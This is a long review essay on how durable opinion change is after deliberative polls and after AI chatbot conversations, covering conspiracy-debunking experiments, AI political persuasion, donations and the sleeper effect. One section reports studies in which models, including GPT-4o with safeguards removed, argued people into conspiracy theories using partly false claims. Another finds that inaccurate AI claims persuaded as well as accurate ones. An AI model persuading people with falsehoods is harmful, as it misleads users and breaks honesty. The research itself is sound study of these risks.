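| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters and counts | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |
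| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65 | 75 | 74 | 90% |

Republicans accounted for much of the movement on voting by felons. Their support rose from 35% to 57%, and was still at 48% three months later. Democrats accounted for most of the change on audits, going from 43% before the event to 55% at the follow-up.

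These figures probably overstate how durable the changes were overall. The lab's report covers only changes in policy views that still differed significantly from the control group's after three months, so a proposal whose support rose by 15 points and then fell all the way back would not appear. These shares also leave out the control group.

Opinions about election rules may also last longer than opinions about immigration or foreign policy, perhaps because people hear less about them afterwards. But the shorter interval alone could explain much of the contrast. If support for letting felons vote kept falling at the same exponential rate, the original 15-point gain would be 8 points after three months and about 2 after ten. A survey at ten months might then have found no clear effect.

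The organisers ran a larger poll on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants and a separately drawn control group of 661. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. In a question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute, someone asked whether people return to their old opinions when they go back to their bubbles. The organisers replied, "They do what you say to some degree." They had no follow-up data for this poll yet, but said earlier polls had shown both some fading and some surprising persistence.

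Researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that participants who considered climate change more important to their vote were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed hardly any such link. Crime, which nobody had discussed at the event, was linked to party preference equally strongly in both groups.

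Participants who still thought climate unimportant were less likely to want a Democratic Congress than controls who gave it the same rating. This suggests that deliberation helped people connect an issue to their vote, whichever way that led them. However, the survey measured the importance of climate after the event, and the event may have changed who considered it important. Participants and controls who gave the issue the same rating may therefore have differed from the start.

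More than 400 young voters took part in a deliberative poll in July 2024. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports surveys of participants before and after that year's election. She found that some opinion changes persisted, including greater support for bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment. Her summary gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how much of the immediate change remained.

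### Whether a considered judgment has to last

Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter much for public consultation if opinions later revert. A government that asks for advice wants to know what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments, and it learns this at the end of the weekend. Ten months later, participants have forgotten some of what they learned, returned to their usual friends and news, and perhaps heard only one side's account of recent events. Their new answers show what people think under ordinary conditions, which an ordinary poll could have measured more cheaply.

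Courts similarly take a jury's verdict when the jurors have just heard the evidence, and do not ask for another a year later, when they may have forgotten most of the testimony.

If this is right, the necessity claim is false, because people can reach a considered judgment and then lose it. But the argument does not show that the participants in Dallas had reached one. They might have changed their views because they liked the people in their group or wanted to please the organisers, so the organisers need other evidence that they weighed reasons.

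In the climate poll, participants whose worry about the environment and belief in the dangers of climate change increased most also moved furthest towards supporting action, and this link was stronger than in the control group. This is what one would expect if they had changed their minds about policy for reasons to do with the climate. But they could also have come to support a policy first and then adopted the beliefs that justified it.

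Critics can object that people have a weak claim to a judgment they do not keep. Suppose a city holds a deliberative poll on a charge for driving into the centre. At the end of the poll, 60% of the participants support the charge, and the council introduces it as the considered judgment of the public. Ten months later, only 45% of the same people support it. The council is now acting in the name of people who mostly oppose the charge, based on an opinion that some of them held for a few weeks at most.

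*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's related objection that if deliberation changes participants' opinions, many citizens who did not take part will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them. Participants who have returned to their old opinions are in much the same position, even though they once agreed with the recommendation.

Defenders of deliberative polls can argue that a poll's recommendation shows what the public would think under good conditions, so people can disagree with it later without proving it wrong. A participant who has turned against the recommendation may just have forgotten the reasons she accepted during the poll. Similarly, a man who spent a week comparing pensions might forget why he chose his, but he would be sensible to trust that choice over a vague feeling that another one sounds better.

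This reply is convincing when people have forgotten the arguments or have since heard only one side, but much weaker when they have learned something new. By July 2020, a participant might have changed her mind about health care because of a pandemic that nobody in Dallas could have considered. Her later judgment would then be a better guide for policy, even if she formed it alone.

We also have a little evidence about which opinions participants acted on. Policy scores predicted votes more strongly among participants than among controls, and this difference was largest for the scores from July 2020 (a coefficient of −1.075) and smallest for those from the end of the weekend (−0.781). Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants voted more in line with their policy views. It also suggests that they voted according to the opinions they had returned to, which favours the objection.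 But the July survey was closer to the election, and the gap between the coefficients may be due to chance.

Organisers could test the reply at the follow-up. They could send a random half of the participants an updated briefing, show them their answers from before the event, from the end of it and from the follow-up, and ask which they now stand by. If most chose their end-of-event answers, those would be the opinions they reach whenever they have the arguments in front of them, and the council could reasonably rely on them. If most preferred their latest answers even after reading the briefing, it would be hard to keep calling the end-of-event answers their considered judgment.

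Fishkin and colleagues accept that reversion is a problem for the more ambitious aim of making elections themselves more deliberative, because an opinion that has disappeared by election day cannot affect the vote. Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups a few weeks before voting. People's considered judgments would then have to last only until they voted.

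## Conspiracy beliefs after conversations with a chatbot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot changed conspiracy believers' views, and the effect did not seem to fade over two months. By comparison, most of the change in policy opinions after the weekend in Dallas had disappeared within ten months. Their 2024 study started a line of research on such conversations and is often cited as evidence that believers really reconsidered.

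### The original experiments

In the first of two experiments, Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered 774 people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher. A random 60% of participants then discussed the theory with the model, which received their reasons and instructions to argue against them as persuasively as it could. The rest talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average.

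Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. Relative to its initial level, it fell by 21% in the treated group and 1% in the control group. In a second experiment, which worded the opening question differently, the difference between groups was 12.3 points. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

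Only the first experiment had follow-ups, after 10 days and two months. Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 points in each direction. If belief in the control group also stayed level, the persistence ratio was about 1, with a range of roughly 0.86 to 1.14 based on that interval. In the AI tutoring experiment, however, belief in psychological myths fell by 10 points over two months among people whom nobody had tried to correct. If the control group's belief in the conspiracy experiment had fallen by even 5 points, the ratio would be 0.7.

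To check the effect of dropout, Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned completely to their old beliefs. This left an effect of 12.7 points, about three quarters of the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later reported return rates at the first follow-up of 78.0% in one group and 78.7% in the other. That would mean 22% were missing, although the two papers may have counted from different starting samples. The similar return rates make differential attrition less of a concern but don't rule it out.

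### The expression of concern

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a possible problem while a journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues had told the journal that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that the public dataset contained extra rows spliced together by an error in merging code. They said a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected analysis.

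The corrected data are in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which they updated in the public archive Dryad on 29 September 2026. The first experiment now has 748 participants and the second 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

The record repeats the paper's main findings, but its description gives no corrected estimates for the follow-ups and refers readers to a larger archive for the full table of corrections. As of early October 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction.

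Removing 26 of the 774 people in the first experiment is unlikely to eliminate an immediate effect of 16.8 points. The claim that the effect didn't fade is less certain, because it depends on the smaller group who came back. If the corrected effect at two months were 3.4 points lower and the immediate effect stayed the same, the ratio of the later effect to the immediate one would fall from 1 to 0.8. Until someone outside the team has checked the new values, it is safer to say that most of the effect remained than that all of it did.

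### Repetitions and later follow-ups

Researchers have replicated the immediate effect several times. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, which used the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. Evidence from outside the original team is harder to assess. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, but the article gives no figures and does not mention a follow-up.

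Fewer studies have tested persistence. One involved 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the others were in one of two control conditions. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research. Its *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* says that the conversations durably reduced belief, but "durably" alone does not specify how much of the effect remained. ADL also reports that participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

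The best evidence on claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election comes from a subgroup in the 2024 study. Right after the conversation, the subgroup's belief had fallen 10.6 points more than the control group's (95% interval 5.5 to 15.7). The follow-up estimates combine all the theories, so they don't show whether this change lasted.

The experiments on the attempt to kill Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk dealt with conspiracy theories that were only days old. Costello and colleagues found that a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated one. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* quotes Cornell University's estimate that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as a list of facts. But the list lowered belief by only about 1 point, so a small error in that figure could greatly change the ratio.

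We cannot calculate a persistence ratio from these experiments because the follow-ups asked about other theories instead of the original ones. After a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people in the debunking group had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk follow-up, which the researchers had publicly registered in advance, did not find this kind of carry-over. Conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan were only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher.

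Costello and colleagues also estimated that 12% of each person's change in belief about Kirk's death carried over to beliefs about the church attack, and 19% to beliefs in other popular theories. These percentages describe how individuals' answers were related, not how much of the treatment effect remained, so they aren't persistence ratios. If a man accidentally overstated his belief in the first survey, for example, his later answers would all be lower, and the calculation would count the drop as a lasting change. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

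### What makes people believe less

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the conversation and its measurement on 1,290 believers. The table shows how far belief fell on the 100-point scale.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies of about half the length | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
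| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating came before participants described their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. The model's replies in that version still described people's theories as false but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy, such as requests to think about the victims of 9/11. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

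An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* reported no effect from this version, but the 2026 paper reports a small fall in belief (interval 1.4 to 6.3 points). Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points after the unrelated conversations in the second experiment.

The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so the experiment might have missed a smaller effect of a friendly tone or a neutral-seeming source. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed source citations and precise detail, so we can't tell which of these mattered most.

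In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the effect seems not to have depended on back-and-forth conversation.

A special trust in machines as impartial is unlikely to explain why people gave way to the chatbot. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that their beliefs changed whether they thought the messenger was a machine or a person. But people may defer to human experts too, so a stricter test would present the same messages as the work of an anonymous amateur.

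*Just the Facts* measured belief only right after the exchange, so it explains the immediate effect but not why the effect might last. To find out whether evidence also makes the change durable, researchers would have to follow up both the standard group and the group that received no evidence. They would need a much larger sample for the second group because its immediate effect was less than 4 points.

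### Arguing for the conspiracy

If people responded only to good evidence, it should be much harder for a chatbot to convince them of a false theory than to talk them out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot then argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief. The study did not include a group that had an unrelated conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups.

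| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote a theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. The other models moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions unless the models had to be accurate. Without safeguards, 26.5% of GPT-4o's checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories somewhat stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5).

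The one advantage of arguments against the theories was that they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for the theories moved only 7% that far.

Requiring accuracy weakened the case for the theories, partly because the model sometimes started arguing against them once it listed facts. But even when the model argued for a theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. This suggests that people respond to how strong the evidence looks. Accurate claims could still mislead them, since a model can select true details that look suspicious and leave out the context that explains them.

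### Whether believers reflected

Costello and colleagues argued in 2024 that people had seriously considered the AI's arguments, as in the central route of Petty and Cacioppo's model, because the drop in belief lasted and extended to other conspiracy theories. As in the humility study, they inferred deep thought from persistence without measuring how deeply people had thought.

Spillover to other conspiracy theories is a separate kind of evidence. Belief in the other theories that participants had endorsed at the start fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, an effect of 6.1 points. Two months later, the effect was 5.3 points, a persistence ratio of 0.88 on the original, uncorrected data. A woman who discovers that her evidence for a faked moon landing was poor might well re-examine her reasons for believing in chemtrails.

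When the AI argued for a theory, belief in other theories also rose. People may have become more trusting or more suspicious of official accounts in general. Such spillover shows that the conversation affected more than one belief, but it could come from careless generalisation as easily as from careful thought.

The tailored evidence is a better reason to suspect reflection. The model addressed each person's stated reasons, so people could compare its replies with what they already believed. *Just the Facts* asked people whose belief had fallen what about the AI's comments had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts and logic, but the wording of the question invited that answer.

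People more inclined towards *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, also changed their beliefs more in the 2024 study. But the researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led people to see themselves as more open-minded.

The first argument against reflection is that the conversation was unequal. The standard version in *Just the Facts* contained about 1,200 words and 26 factual claims, far more than anyone could check in a few minutes. The model could always produce another claim, while the believer had to rely on memory. A believer who runs out of replies may lower his rating without being convinced, as an amateur might concede to a skilled debater and still feel that something was wrong.

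Shorter replies worked at least as well, so the effect does not require all the information in the longer ones. But even the conversations with shorter replies contained about 18 claims, and people had to take most of them on trust.

That trust was well placed in the 2024 study, where a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true. Believing a reliable source without checking every claim is often reasonable. But participants in the later experiments also accepted false claims, so their trust in the model does not show that they could tell whether it was reliable.

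None of these studies measured how people would respond to the best available reply to the AI's arguments. Participants had to defend their theories without an informed advocate to point out weak steps in the model's case. If a theory is plainly false, even the best reply may be poor, but a person who has understood the evidence should then be able to explain what is wrong with that reply.

At the two-month follow-up, researchers could randomly choose half of the treated group and half of the control group to read the strongest published defence of their theory and respond to it before rating their belief again. The researchers could then correct any false claims in the defence. If treated participants kept their new opinion and could explain where the defence failed, this would be much better evidence of reflection than persistence alone. If they returned to the theory, their change of opinion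 may have depended on the model's ability to out-argue them.

### Whether induced false beliefs would last

The experiments that promoted conspiracy theories cannot show how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them right after measuring the increase. They told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were easily corrected, but the correction was unusually strong because it discredited the source and answered its claims.

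People whom the AI had talked out of a theory never faced an equally strong attempt to reverse the change. In the experiment with the newer models, they received corrections of false claims the AI had made while debunking, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. This is modest evidence that their new opinions did not depend on those claims. But the corrections did not argue for the theory, so they did not test whether the new opinions would survive an equally strong case for it.

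If researchers had left the induced beliefs uncorrected and found that they lasted two months, as the debunking effect apparently did, persistence could not distinguish people the AI had informed from people it had deceived. That result would not by itself refute the sufficiency claim, because reflective change can start from false premises. The claim would fail if the beliefs also lasted among people who had accepted the AI's assertions without weighing them.

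A harmless invented theory would allow a fairer test. An AI could argue that the judges of a nineteenth-century bridge competition had secretly agreed on the winner, giving some people detailed evidence and only confidently repeating the claim to others. Researchers could get participants' consent to possible deception beforehand and correct them after two months instead of immediately. If repetition produced a smaller change that lasted just as well, persistence would be a very weak sign that people had thought about the evidence.

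## Political and moral opinions after conversations with AI systems

Conversations with AI systems have had less lasting effects on political opinions than they seemed to have on conspiracy beliefs. Researchers have followed up after two weeks to ten months, and generally found that less of the effect remained after longer delays. The longest follow-up also roughly tests whether opinions fade sooner when people had little chance to question them.

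### Moral principles after two weeks

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the language model GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever does most for overall well-being. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

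In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, and in the other half it doesn't. People who reject the harm in both halves get a high deontological score, and people who reject it only when it isn't worth it get a high utilitarian score. These were the averages:

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | 2 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
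| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

This experiment had no untreated group, so the closest substitute for a persistence ratio is the share of the gap between the two chatbots that remained. The gap fell from 0.90 to 0.52 in deontological scores, a ratio of 0.58, and from 0.94 to 0.77 in utilitarian scores, a ratio of 0.82.

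Lyu and colleagues conclude that the shift towards deontology partly decayed while the shift towards utilitarianism remained stable, because the decline within each group was statistically significant for deontology but not for utilitarianism. But they did not test whether the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16, differed from each other. Their test statistics imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.3 for the difference, so chance could easily explain the difference.

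They also take the persistence as a sign that people internalised the arguments instead of merely complying. However, the follow-up used the same dilemmas people had discussed with the chatbot, and some may have remembered its verdicts. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence of a wider change. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to support policies ranging from abortion rights to the torture of terrorists, although the chatbot had not discussed any policy. But participants rated the policies right after the conversations, so we don't know whether this effect lasted.

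### Political opinions after a month

The one-month follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also concerned GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The model was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. These figures imply an immediate effect of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, of which about 4 remained after a month.

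Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), people who talked to the pro-Trump model ended up about 3 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one.

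Over a month later, 84% of the participants answered again. The difference between the groups was about 26% of its original size, but was not distinguishable from zero. An effect of less than one point is hard to detect even in a sample this large.

Lin and colleagues had expected this problem and planned a different calculation, which follows individuals instead of comparing groups:

later change = b₀ + b₁ × immediate change + b₂ × starting answer

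Both changes are measured from the person's answer before the conversation. If people keep all of their immediate change, b₁ should be 1, and if they keep none, it should be 0. Its estimated value was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. When Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original opinion, b₁ fell to 0.25.

In their simulations, this method detected persistence 85% of the time, compared with 41% for a comparison of groups. But the simulations assumed that the conversation had caused every immediate change. As in the experiment on Charlie Kirk's killing, a careless first answer can make the later ones look like a lasting change. Controlling for the first answer doesn't solve this, because other people gave the same answer and meant it. b₁ can therefore be above zero even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. Careless answers right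 after the conversation can also make b₁ too low.

Lin and colleagues say that leaving out the starting answer makes hardly any difference, but their figure for candidate preference is 0.72 without it and 0.34 with it. The 0.72 and its interval also appear in another of their analyses, so this may be a copying error.

Comparing the groups avoids the problem with b₁ but is very imprecise. The pro-Harris model initially raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.06 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump model, and the difference was 2.97 points at the follow-up, a ratio of 0.97. The pro-Trump model's effect on votes for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04, a ratio of 0.02. Each follow-up estimate could be off by about 2.5 points in either direction, so both effects could have persisted at the same ratio, such as 0.4.

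Lin and colleagues also asked people what they remembered of the conversation. If opinions last because people remember the reasons for them, those who could recall something should have kept more of their change. b₁ was 0.17 higher for them, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.40. This difference is not statistically significant, but it is half the overall figure, so memory may still matter a good deal. The memory test was also easy to pass, since it counted anyone who recalled anything at all.

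In similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland, models that had to avoid facts and evidence were much less persuasive. In Poland, for example, the model arguing for Karol Nawrocki moved people by 5.2 points under its normal instructions and by 0.4 without facts. The follow-up covered only the American experiment, so it cannot show whether changes based on facts also last longer.

### Donations after four and a half months

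In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. In one experiment, about giving to the charity Save the Children, 2,888 people talked by text to the model Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

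About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither effect was still detectable. The AI's advantage over the fundraisers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so probably no more than a third of it remained.

This doesn't necessarily mean people had changed their minds about the charity. Some who gave generously the first time may have felt they had done their share. The charity also kept the first donations, whatever the donors thought later.

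### Policy opinions after five to ten months

The other three experiments covered ten British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

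At the follow-up, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, after a median of ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third. The effects are relative to the control group:

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4), compared with 5.6 points at first.

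About 69% of the three experiments' 4,055 participants returned for the follow-up. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the returners and calculated bounds for differential attrition, and the AI's advantage remained in both checks. They estimated the immediate effects from the conversations they followed up, so the persistence ratios compare effects in the same people. They did not preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

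These checks test the comparison between AI and human persuaders, so they provide less support for the 1.9-point effect, which depends on a comparison with the control group. As a rough guide, if the 31% of people who dropped out had all returned to their old opinions, the AI's average effect across everyone would be about 1.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the practical importance of such small effects may depend on how often people talk to AI systems. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 770 Italians, who each discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion. These ratings cannot give a persistence ratio, because everyone talked to a model and judged their own change. The dataset includes only people who completed all four sessions,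 of the 2,644 who registered.

### Less time to argue back

The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average in less than a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. People waiting for a debater could therefore use that time to think of objections to a short message, while people talking to the AI immediately had several paragraphs to read. The AI made about 37 checkable claims over the whole conversation.

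Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may have left people less opportunity to question what the AI told them. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with less scrutiny should fade sooner, so the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans', but they did not.

The result rules out the AI's effect decaying much faster than the humans' effect. If the AI had kept only half as large a share of its effect as the humans did, it would have lost its lead, but it was still ahead at the follow-up. However, the remaining effects are too small to show that the AI's effect lasted better. If the humans had also kept 14%, their effect would have been 1.0 points, well within the interval. The data are even consistent with the AI keeping 18% (2.3 points) and the humans 20% (1.5 points).

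Nobody measured how much people thought, either. The AI replied quickly, but people did not have to, because a conversation ended only after four minutes without activity. The AI's longer messages may also have given them more to think about. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. If the fuller messages made people think more, the elaboration likelihood model would predict that the AI's effects should last at least as long as the humans' effects, and the results also fit that prediction. But people may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them. That would be a peripheral cue, and the model would then predict faster decay.

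Comparing the fast AI with the slowed-down one would be a better test, because both are AI systems and people were randomly assigned to them. The slow version's immediate effect was about 4 points smaller. If slower, shorter messages let people question the arguments more, a larger share of that effect should last. Suppose the slow version kept 28% of an effect of 9.7 points and the fast one kept 14% of an effect of 13.9. The remaining effects would be about 2.7 and 1.9 points, and the researchers would need a much larger follow-up to tell them apart. They would also have to vary speed and length separately to find out which mattered.

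### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and inaccurate ones were just as strongly associated with people's sense that they had learned a lot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* similarly found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

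These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims, but they suggest that people were poor at separating good evidence from bad. This weakens the case for treating a lasting effect as a sign that people had examined the evidence well, because some lasting changes may have rested on false claims.

But it does not refute the sufficiency claim, because reflective change can start from false premises. The accuracy findings also concern the immediate effect. To learn whether the effects of false claims last as long as those of accurate ones, researchers could randomly assign people to accurate or inaccurate arguments that are equally persuasive at first, then ask for their opinions again months later.

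### From one month to ten

| Study | Opinion or behaviour | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral principles | 2 weeks | 58% and 82% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British policy | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Donations | 4.5 months | Not detectable |
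| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

A researcher who had only the one-month result for British policy might extrapolate from it in two ways. She might assume that the effect remaining after one month, about 39% of the original, is permanent, as the levelling-off in the study of newspaper opinion pieces could suggest. An initial effect of 12.9 points would then still be 5.0 points after ten months. Or she might assume exponential decay, in which the effect shrinks by 61% every month. It would then be about 0.1 points after five months and practically zero after ten.

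The actual figure was 1.9 points, and both predictions fall outside its interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect seems to have kept shrinking after the first month, but more slowly than at the start.

The comparison is imperfect because the two results come from different experiments. Both involved British adults and several of the same researchers, but the later experiments used newer models, longer conversations and other policy questions, so their effects might not have been at 39% after one month. To trace the decay properly, researchers could randomly assign each participant to a single follow-up after one, five or ten months. No one's answers would then be affected by an earlier follow-up.

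If the one-month figure does apply to both, more than 60% of the effect that a researcher would have called durable after a month was gone by the later follow-up. The same researcher might have taken the first result as evidence of reflection and the second as evidence against it, although both came from the same conversations.

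## Persuasion that grows with time

Most of the effects described so far shrank after the first measurement. A *sleeper effect*, by contrast, is a persuasive effect that is larger at a later measurement than immediately after the message. Psychologists have mostly looked for it in people who receive a message together with a reason to distrust it. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason for distrust sooner than they forget the message, so they become more persuaded without learning anything new in its favour.

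Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, distinguish two forms of the sleeper effect. In the *absolute* form, agreement with a message from a distrusted source rises over time, and rises more than in a control group. In the *relative* form, the message's effect only fades less than that of the same message from a trusted source. If the trusted version's effect falls from 10 points to 4 while the distrusted version's stays at 3, the gap nearly closes even though neither version has become more persuasive.

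Recovery from a backlash doesn't count as persuasion that grows with time either. If a message from a hated politician first pushes people 3 points below the control group and they later return to the control group's level, the message still hasn't persuaded them.

### Army films and distrusted sources

During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and asked for their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's summary, the difference between soldiers who had and had not seen the film was larger after nine weeks. But the effect appeared on only some of the opinion questions, and the 1949 report gave no way to predict which ones. When researchers ask many questions, a few differences may grow by chance.

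Hovland and Weiss (1951) attributed the same articles on four topics, including atomic submarines and antihistamines, to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted versions lost influence over time, while the distrusted ones held steady or gained slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín calculate that the distrusted versions gained 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the topic, but none of these gains was distinguishable from zero on its own.

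In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) tried seven times to produce the absolute sleeper effect, with a total of 656 people. The messages argued against penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or for huge doses of vitamin C. Some versions came from a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine, and in others the researchers said the content was not necessarily factual. Ten to 14 days later, agreement with these distrusted messages had hardly changed. The experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

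Agreement with messages from a trusted source did fall, at least among people who had not read counterarguments beforehand. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that this decay alone could explain the earlier findings. Yet about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves described the sleeper effect as established. Capon and Hulbert's review of the research, *The Sleeper Effect* (1973), had already found that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions.

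### How a doubt can fade before an argument

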